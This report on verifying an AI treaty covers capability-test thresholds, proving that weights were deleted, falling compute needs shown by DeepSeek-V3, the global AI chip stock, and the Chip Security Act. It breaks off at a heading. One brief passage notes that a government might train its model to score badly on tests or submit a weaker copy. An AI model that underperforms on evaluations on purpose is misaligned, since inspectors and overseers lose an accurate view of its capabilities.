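If tests are good enough to adjust a threshold, governments could base the limit on test results instead of training compute. Such a limit would cover a small but dangerous biological model and exempt a large harmless one. It would not need constant revision as algorithms improve.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, calls for classified tests, rather than a compute threshold, to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model". The tests would measure the system's ability to help with cyberattacks and cyber defence. Under the order, the government asks developers for 30 days to examine such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme is voluntary, so it could miss models from developers that decline to take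 part.

Developers can run capability tests on partly trained versions of a model, but they can test the finished model only after they have paid to train it and have its weights. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because tests designed to find particular dangers cannot detect kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. There is also no agreed pass mark. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

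A model's results can also improve after the test without any change to its weights. Ansari describes how a model of modest ability becomes a powerful agent once a developer connects it to tools and gives it a lasting memory. Inspectors would have to guess which tools people will build over the next few years. Under a treaty, a government may also want its own model to look weak. It could train the model to do badly on the tests, or submit a less capable version and keep the better one.

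### Proving that a model is gone

Even if inspectors found a model that broke the limit and its owner agreed to delete it, other governments would want proof that no copy remained. According to Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, nobody yet knows how to provide that proof.

The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second. Training also produces many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and regularly save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, in case something fails. Even an inspector who watched engineers wipe every disk in a data centre would not know whether copies had already been taken elsewhere.

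Tamper-proof records of every copy would not solve this, because attackers can sometimes recover weights from the electrical or other physical signals that a chip gives off. Barnett points out that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider, since the developer owns the machines. Even a government that had deleted everything could not prove it. Disarmament was easier to prove with missiles, because a satellite could photograph a dismantled silo.

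If governments cannot confirm that a model is gone, they can try to stop anyone from running it. This is much harder than watching for training, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a single cluster of a few chips, and inspectors would have to find and monitor very small groups of chips. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent dangerous models from being trained, by banning training runs above a compute threshold and moving all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres. Both measures would have to be in place before the first dangerous model was finished.

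## DeepSeek-V3 and the falling compute needed for a given capability

How quickly a training-compute threshold has to come down depends on how fast better methods cut the FLOP needed for a given capability. The best-known example of such a cut is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek claimed results comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time, from a training run that cost under $6 million. V3 was cheap to train mostly because methods had been improving for a decade. Estimates of how much they reduce the compute needed range from a factor of about 3 per year to a factor of 60, so a threshold set 100 times below a dangerous level might last between one and four years.

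### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's slower-linked H100s for China. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the time and cost:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
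| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The main stage took about 54 days. The $2 is an assumed rental price. If an H800 costs about as much as an H100 ($25,000), the cluster would have cost about $51 million to buy.

DeepSeek says that the total leaves out its earlier research and test runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) allows a partial estimate of that compute, because it calculates how much was used in the published experiments for each technique in V3. The experiments for the five techniques that DeepSeek developed itself used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 16% of the final run. This is a minimum because papers rarely report failed experiments. The total also seems to leave out the training of the R1-series reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3.

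The $5.6 million figure is a reasonable estimate of what the training run would cost someone who already had DeepSeek's method, but not of what V3 cost to develop. The cost of repeating the run matters more for a limit on training, because DeepSeek published much of its method.

### Where the savings came from

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of the parameters sit in groups called experts. For each token, a small router picks 8 experts out of 256, and the others do nothing. This design is a *mixture of experts*. The usual formula, with only the active parameters, gives V3's training compute:

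6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13 tokens) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If DeepSeek-V3 had used every parameter for every token, it would have taken 18 times as much compute. The saving for a given capability is smaller, because a model that used all 671 billion parameters would presumably have been better. Published estimates put the gain from mixtures of experts at about a factor of two.

Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers used to penalise the model for this during training, but a strong penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts the router after each training step so that it sends fewer tokens to overloaded experts and more to underused ones.

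DeepSeek used other techniques to get more computation out of each chip. It did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which is faster, and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while they exchanged data, which hid most of the delay from the slow links. Each H800 averaged about 343 trillion FLOP/s in the main training stage, almost exactly what Meta got from each H100 for Llama 3.1 405B, so these techniques probably just made up for the worse hardware. V3 took about a tenth of Llama's chip-hours because it needed about a tenth of the FLOP.

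V3 also saves memory after training by compressing the intermediate results that a language model has to store for all the text in a conversation. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this cuts the memory those results take up by as much as 93.3%, so the same chips can serve more users. But at 8 bits each, V3's parameters still fill 671 gigabytes, more than eight H800s can hold.

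### V3 against the trend

Llama 3.1 405B may be a bad baseline for judging DeepSeek-V3's efficiency. V3 looks like an enormous jump in efficiency over Llama. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by 3× a year, it would fall by a factor of only 1.6 in the five months between the two models. But a commenter on Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) describes Llama as one of the models widely believed to have made up for inefficient algorithms with a lot of compute.

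GPT-4 is a fairer comparison, if Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is right. It came out in March 2023, 21 months before V3. If the compute needed fell 3× a year, matching GPT-4 in December 2024 would have taken about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 took slightly more, but in DeepSeek's tests it was about as good as GPT-4o, which was better than GPT-4. So V3 was probably somewhat ahead of a 3× trend. It was not obviously ahead of a 6× trend, on which matching GPT-4 would have taken only 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

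Ordinary scaling formulas also predict V3's training compute quite well. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours from the model's size, close to the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported. This comparison doesn't test whether the formulas would also predict V3's capability.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which has the same architecture as V3, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says this is less mysterious if efficiency improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of stronger models. In September 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp. Epoch estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only 15% more than V3, although this probably leaves out most of the post-training. V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the testing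 firm Artificial Analysis's index, which averages ten benchmarks. No model in Scher's data had reached 65 with less compute.

Liang Wenfeng says DeepSeek is short of chips, and a company in that position might well improve its models while keeping its training runs about the same size. Efficiency let DeepSeek compete but did not remove its need for chips.

### How researchers measure the trend

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed for a fixed result. A method that gets the same result from half the compute has a *compute-equivalent gain* of two. Developers adopt new methods and buy more chips at the same time, which makes it difficult to work out how much each contributed.

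Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with a formula for *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a test text. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and related each model's loss to its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

They then let each parameter and each token count for a little more every year, and fitted the yearly increases to the data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two increases multiply. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14 months), or fell roughly 3× a year. Epoch AI reports that newer data widen the range to 1.5× to 64× a year. The study covers only pre-training, the main training stage, so it excludes later gains such as those from training a model to reason.

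A second estimate uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Any one benchmark is too easy for new models or too hard for old ones, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into a single capability scale for 179 models. They used Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute alone improves capability, and attributed the remaining improvement to better software. Epoch AI gives the result as 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×. Scher points out that the main calculation relies on only 12 Llama models.

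Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead measured *catch-up* progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. Across these lines, which cover 2023 to 2025, the median fall is 16× a year, and an average that gives more weight to the better-documented scores is about 60× a year.

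For example, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model performed better with about a tenth of the training compute.

The individual lines are noisy, ranging from 2× a year to about 30,000×. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be more than 200-million-fold. When Scher removed Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 from the main data, the average fell from about 60× to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. Scher's best guess, taking other studies into account, is 20×, with a range of 2× to 200×. The commenter who objected to Llama thought the method unreliable but still forecast that the compute needed to score 65 would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

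All these numbers may be too high. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) points out that newer developers aim their training data at the benchmarks. The older Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 trained on vast amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Researcher Parker Whitfill objects that the 2024 study assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI says correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

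Estimates can mislead even when they agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three well-known figures, all between 3× and 4× a year, measure different things. One is based on the price of using models and isn't directly about training.

Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10× a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. It also says that this guess might change from day to day. The evidence for "several times a year" is fairly good, because different methods all support it, but nobody can responsibly write a precise rate into a treaty.

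### How long a threshold would last

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and a treaty bans runs above 10^24. The capability needs 100 times the permitted compute. If nothing else changes, the time until it fits under the threshold is:

years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute)

| Yearly fall | 10-fold gap | 100-fold gap | 1,300-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.5 years |
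| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 20× | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |

The last column is for a developer with only eight H100s. Running for a year at 30% utilisation, they perform about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1/1,300 of 10^26. The calculation ignores memory limits, which would make it hard to train a large model on so few chips.

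A stricter threshold adds surprisingly little time. Making it ten times lower adds 2.1 years if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, but only about seven months if it falls 60× a year. The uncertainty about this rate matters more, since within the range for the 6× estimate alone, a 100-fold gap could last anywhere from 1.2 to 6.6 years.

Members could keep lowering the threshold instead. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, maintaining the 100-fold gap for five years would mean lowering the threshold from 10^24 to about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in five days. Barnett thinks limits based on compute would probably become infeasible by about that point, for example if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. But the trend is far from certain to continue that long. Ho and Besiroglu's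 group found no compelling evidence that extremely small training runs could match much larger ones, now or in the future.

Which row of the table applies depends on whether anyone has already built the model. Catching up is faster partly because developers can train on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If a treaty stopped everyone before the first dangerous model existed, there would be no such model to learn from, and Scher's 16× to 60× would probably be too fast. If one developer had finished such a model before the treaty began, the faster rates would be more relevant, at least if others could get its outputs. The 3× estimate is probably too slow in either case because it leaves out post-training.

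### Could a cap on chips slow the research?

These calculations assume that algorithms improve as quickly under a treaty as they do now. Researchers need chips for their experiments, so a cap might slow them down too. In a 2025 study, Barnett tested this on 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including some carried over from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP for all the experiments reported in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

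About half of the 36 innovations would have fitted under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the innovations took negligible computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics that a short trial could test. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. For example, PTD-P, a method for spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

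Barnett concludes that neither caps on compute alone nor US export controls are likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Some treaty proposals would therefore restrict efficiency research too.

The figure for eight H100s is less certain than it appears, because Barnett's table gives a hardware speed for only 23 of the innovations, of which 13 or 14 fit under the cap. The 13 without a speed include several of the biggest projects. Nine of those 13 used between 6.5 × 10^22 and 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s between ten months and five years. DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts would have taken about 19 months, and its memory-saving technique about two years. A cap of eight H100s would have delayed V3's main innovations, though it might not have prevented them.

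Barnett also notes that the study omits failed experiments, most of the later work to show that an idea holds up at scale, post-training, and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret. It also counts innovations without weighing how useful each was. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully, run smaller tests, and look for ideas that suit small clusters.

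The compute used for each innovation is also rising. Excluding innovations that took almost no compute, the FLOP per innovation grew 2.53× a year (range 1.86× to 3.38×), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14× (1.44× to 2.76×). The amount of computing a dollar bought grew only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But researchers may run bigger experiments simply because they have more chips, so the trend does not prove that innovations require more compute.

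### Who gains from better algorithms

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of better algorithms. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to reach a given capability. The *performance effect* is that everyone gets more out of the compute they have. The developers with the most compute are therefore still likely to reach new capabilities first, which gives governments some warning before a dangerous capability spreads.

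A treaty that capped everyone at the same level would reduce that warning. Many developers could be training right up to the cap, so several might reach a dangerous capability at about the same time once algorithms improved enough to make it possible under the cap.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason to think large developers benefit more. Extrapolating the 2024 study's trend implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. When Gundlach and colleagues swapped older components back into small modern models one at a time, they could explain less than a 10-fold gain. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at different sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a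 higher level.

Extended to the larger training runs of 2023, the results give a total gain of 3,360×:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two gains grow with the size of the run and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20×.

This means some apparent progress comes from buying more chips. If a developer used the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year and only made it bigger, its efficiency would seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with size. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

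They also think a cap could stop researchers from recognising a good idea, because a method that matters greatly in a large run may look unremarkable in a small one. This qualifies Barnett's result, since a team with eight H100s could have invented the transformer without learning how much better it becomes at scale. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

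Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but the evidence thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude. They did not test changes in data, which may account for much of the progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared model designs and open datasets from 2019 to 2025 in a small-scale test. On what Patel and Han call a naive reading, better data mattered much more than better model designs. Epoch AI adds that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does.

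A cap would also come too late to prevent the gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe. They calculated the 3,360× gain for training runs of about 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of a 10^24 threshold. A developer who obeyed such a threshold would therefore already have the full benefit of the transformer on its existing chips.

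## The stock of AI chips already installed

A limit on new chips would leave a lot of computing power in place, and better algorithms make every existing chip more useful. By the middle of 2026, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 31 million H100s. They had sold more than half of that capacity in the previous twelve months, so if production stopped, most of the remaining capacity would be in nearly new chips.

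### How large the stock is

The 31 million figure combines two estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025 and 20 million by year-end. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the computing power of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

Growth has slowed a little. In January 2026 Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when sales of Nvidia's H100 rose sharply, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even so, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report that the world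 is on pace for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times as many as in August 2026. Reaching that total would require a lot of spending on AI chips and data centres. Such spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after 2026.

These figures compare chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The stock grew 4.6-fold in the same year on Li's index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent and keeps a long text in memory. GB300 systems, which use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, do much better on this index than on peak speed because they have more memory and faster links. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the findings, says that a GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200. It also reports that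 the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output in a test on one large model, so the index is far from exact. But a treaty that counted only peak speed could miss much of the growth in what the chips can do for users.

### How Epoch makes the estimates

Chip companies rarely publish the number of chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with revenue, divides it among chip types using the company's comments to investors, and then divides by an average price:

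chips sold ≈ revenue from that type of chip ÷ average price

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the number of chips sold by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia earned about $126 billion from the H100 and H200 up to October 2025, which at about $30,000 each is 4.2 million chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, separately said that the company had sold 4 million of them outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. For Blackwell chips, Epoch's estimate was 2.5 million and Huang's figure was 3 million. Epoch's numbers are fairly close for an outside estimate, but a 15% error in Blackwell sales alone is nearly half a million chips.

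The evidence for other companies is weaker. Google buys its AI chips, called TPUs, through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides by a modelled price per chip. Epoch relies on outside analysts for Huawei and has least confidence in its Amazon figures. Most of its 90% intervals run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it. If the same applied to the world total, the stock in mid-2026 could be between 21 million and 46 million H100-equivalents. The range for the total may be narrower, since some of the errors should cancel out, but nobody could enforce a ceiling using numbers this rough, so inspectors would need a full count of the chips.

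Epoch also doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired. It argues that this makes little difference so far because older chips are a small part of the total.

### Who has the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

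Companies that own AI chips often rent them to others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 10% to 15% of the world's working capacity. Epoch AI thinks that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta) together used less than half of that capacity. Much of the rest ran other companies' models or the systems that select posts and advertisements. A limit that covered only the leading AI developers would therefore miss most of the stock, including chips that could be reassigned to training.

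Shares by country are harder to estimate, since American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent capacity there. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not give a breakdown by location. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). That is about 14% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, well above the 5% that Chinese companies own, because it includes rented and smuggled chips. A treaty with national quotas would have to specify which of these figures counts.

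A country's share of spending on AI infrastructure may roughly match its share of installed AI chips, because most of the chips are recent. The research firm IDC expected the United States to account for about 76% of the world's $334 billion of spending in 2025, and China for $39 billion, or 12%, according to IT-Online's *AI infrastructure spending is breaking records* (2026).

The largest data centres are all in the United States. At the start of June 2026, Epoch AI had these five at the top of its list:

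| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of all chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | 2.5% |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | 2.2% |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 560,000 | 1.8% |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 510,000 | 1.6% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 450,000 | 1.5% |

Colossus 2 was due to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July. It could then do a GPT-4-sized training run in about 17 hours, compared with 78 days on 10,000 H100s, assuming the same utilisation. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

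Barnett writes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. That may be right, but Epoch's list doesn't yet confirm it. The ten largest sites held about 14% of the chips sold by mid-2026, and all of the nearly 40 listed sites with working chips together held about a quarter. The remaining chips could be in large data centres that Epoch has not mapped, in small ones, or not yet installed.

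### Limiting production and limiting the stock

A cap on chip production and a cap on the installed stock are easy to confuse. The stock changes each year like this:

next year's stock = this year's stock − failures and retirements + new output

A cap on production affects only new output. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI chips and loses 10% of them each year. If factories make another 100 units a year, the stock grows over three years to 190, 271 and then 344. If they make none, it falls to 90, 81 and then 73. Halting production for three years therefore leaves the stock at about a fifth of what it would have been, but only 27% below its starting level.

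Now suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, near the low end of the published estimates. After three years, a training run needs a twenty-seventh of the original amount. The remaining chips can then do about 20 times as many of these runs as the original 100 units could:

73 × 27 ÷ 100 ≈ 20

The same calculation for other policies gives:

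| What happens to the stock | Units after three years | Runs possible, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.6-fold a year, as in the year to mid-2026 | 1,758 | 475× |
| Factories add 100 units a year | 344 | 93× |
| A treaty caps it at 100, with failed chips replaced | 100 | 27× |
| Factories add nothing | 73 | 20× |

A halt in production would still help a lot, since the figure in the first row is 24 times the figure in the last. But it would slow the growth in dangerous capacity, not reverse it. To keep the number of possible runs constant, the stock would have to shrink by two-thirds every year, to fewer than 4 units after three years.

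The result depends heavily on the assumption that the computation needed for a run falls threefold a year. If it fell tenfold a year, the 73 units could do about 730 times as many runs. If it fell only 1.5-fold a year, because the treaty restricted research or researchers had too few chips for experiments, the units could do about 2.5 times as many. Faster chip failures would limit the increase less. With losses of 30% a year and the original threefold rate, the surviving chips could still do nine times as many runs.

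The example also assumes that owners always use the same share of their chips for training. In a shortage, they might need more chips to serve users, though a government that badly wanted a particular model could move chips from other uses to training. Some training runs might also need newer chips with more memory, which would make an old stock less useful than its speed suggests.

### How long chips last

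Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, but acknowledges that the exact figure is controversial. Chip lifespans within that range would lead to very different outcomes after a production halt. Suppose production and sales had stopped in mid-2026. If every chip lasted exactly three years from its sale, none would be left by mid-2029. If every chip lasted four years, about 60% of the capacity would remain then, because that share had been sold since mid-2025. If every chip lasted six years, nearly all of it would remain.

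Recent rental prices suggest that two-year-old chips are still valuable. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. There is less evidence for older hardware. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026), published by an investment firm, counts about 41,000 A100s and 461,000 chips from the later H100 generation in the clusters it tracks, and says the A100s look like a legacy fleet. So some A100s, which first shipped in 2020, still seem to be in use more than three years after the H100 replaced them as Nvidia's best chip, though the count doesn't show how many have failed.

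Owners often retire a chip that still works because a newer one does more computing for the same electricity and floor space. If factories stopped making new chips, owners would lose that reason and would probably run their old chips longer and strip broken servers for parts. A three-year life today may therefore be a poor estimate of how long chips would last under a treaty.

The stock of working chips would keep growing for a while after production stopped, because cloud companies need time to install what they buy. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. If production had stopped then, installing the rest would have raised the capacity in use by between 25% and 67%. Chips that Nvidia and others had made but not yet sold would have added more.

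### Why a small share can be enough

Barnett argues that the absolute number of untracked chips matters even if inspectors can account for nearly all chips. If they found 99% of the mid-2026 stock, the missing 1% would be about 310,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 31 GPT-4-sized training runs at once, each taking 78 days. When the world's stock was a million, the missing 1% would have been enough for only one run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* similarly notes that a laboratory with a million legal H100-equivalents could do dozens of runs of that size simultaneously.

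A much larger run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 39 days on 100,000 H100s, or 0.3% of the mid-2026 stock. If efficiency tripled each year for three years, a run could reach the same capability in the same time on about 3,700 chips, or roughly one in every 8,400 in that stock.

Missing chips are not necessarily in one place, however. Many would probably belong to universities and small companies that had not filled in a form, and it would be difficult to use them together. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would also be hard to hide because, judging by Sastry and colleagues' figures, it would need over 125 megawatts before cooling. But 3,700 chips would need only about 5 megawatts. Even if nobody made another chip, inspectors who could be confident of finding any dangerous cluster at the start of a treaty might not be confident three years later.

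### Registering, moving, buying and switching off chips

Governments could deal with the existing chips in several ways, and the cheapest is to register them. Most of the work would involve a few companies. Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. The inspectors would not be expensive either. Shavit estimated that 232 would be needed for ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Together, those chips would have almost exactly the computing power that existed in mid-2026.

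The last few per cent would be much harder. Barnett thinks tracking chips already sold is considerably harder than tracking new ones. Governments may refuse to declare chips at military sites, and they may stockpile chips if they expect a ban. Registration alone also does not stop any chip from running.

Consolidation means moving chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, as the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence proposes for all but small clusters. The main burdens are new buildings, power and lost working time. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents needed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, so moving a tenth of the mid-2026 stock would take about 3.5 gigawatts if the monitored sites had no spare capacity. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, though it later cut this to weeks. Consolidation would make small hidden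 clusters less likely, but it would give the host government a large, well-connected cluster to seize if it decided to leave the treaty.

In a buy-back, governments would buy AI chips and destroy them. Nvidia's customers paid about $264 billion for its AI computing products between early 2022 and October 2025, and the stock has grown a lot since then. At $25,000 per H100, buying a tenth of the mid-2026 stock would cost about $78 billion, or perhaps nearer $50 billion for Blackwell chips, which cost less for the same speed. Owners would probably also want compensation for lost rental income. To offset a threefold gain in efficiency in the first year of the example, governments would have to buy 57 of the 90 surviving units. A smaller scheme might be worthwhile for chips scattered among small owners, since these cost the most to inspect, but it wouldn't remove chips that a government wanted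 to keep secret.

The final option is to switch the chips off, which Barnett describes as a last resort if governments cannot trust other ways of monitoring what the chips do. Inspectors from rival countries would check that the chips had no power, which is much simpler than finding out what they were computing. But a full shutdown would stop the AI products that people already use. OpenAI alone has about a billion users, and Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year by the end of March 2026. Closing only the ten largest sites would leave about 86% of the world's capacity. Owners could also switch their chips back on unless somebody destroyed them.

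The longer governments wait, the more computing power they would have to register, move or buy. If the stock keeps growing as it did in the year to mid-2026, that amount will be 2.6 times as large a year from now.

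## The Chip Security Act and what inspectors could verify about a chip

A register of chips is useful only if somebody can confirm that the chips are where their owners say they are. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to come with a way to check that they haven't been moved to China or another embargoed country. In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared the bill, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Engineers can already roughly locate a chip if its owner cooperates. Finding out what the chip computes is much harder, and most methods for doing so are still at the research stage.

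### What the bill requires

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the bill in May 2025. The US House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require *location verification* on every covered chip. Location verification confirms where a chip is without showing what it computes. A House committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

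A later version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the department more time and choice. The department would have 210 days to study the options and report to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. If the president signed a bill with these deadlines in December 2026, exporters would have to comply from about the end of 2027.

The June text covers chips and computers in the export-control categories for advanced AI hardware, but only if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. Gaming cards, ordinary central processors and network switches are exempt, as is every chip inside the United States. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it apparently would not cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner.

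Exporters could meet the requirement in several ways:

- **Inspection.** Someone visits the approved site periodically and counts the chips.
- **Company attestation.** An American company, its subsidiary or another firm that the department trusts declares periodically that it can account for every chip. An American company must also show that it has kept secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.
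- **Signals from the chip.** The chip answers messages from a trusted server, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is.

The department could also accept other methods and set different rules for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company might only have to sign declarations about its data centre in Malaysia, while a local competitor might have to install tracking software.

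Huizenga's text allows the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and to demand the information it needs from anyone who designs, sells or distributes the chips. It does not direct the department to require a "kill switch", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or any physical change to the hardware for location checks. The department could waive the requirements if they harmed both American competitiveness and national security, and if its other export powers had failed to solve the problem.

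By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, The Korea Times reported. Tim Scott's approval of the Match Act on 3 December also covered the Chip Security Act. Eastland's sources said the three chip bills had changed little and expected the full defence package within days. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, because both chambers still had to pass the compromise bill and President Trump had to sign it.

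### How a signal limits a chip's distance

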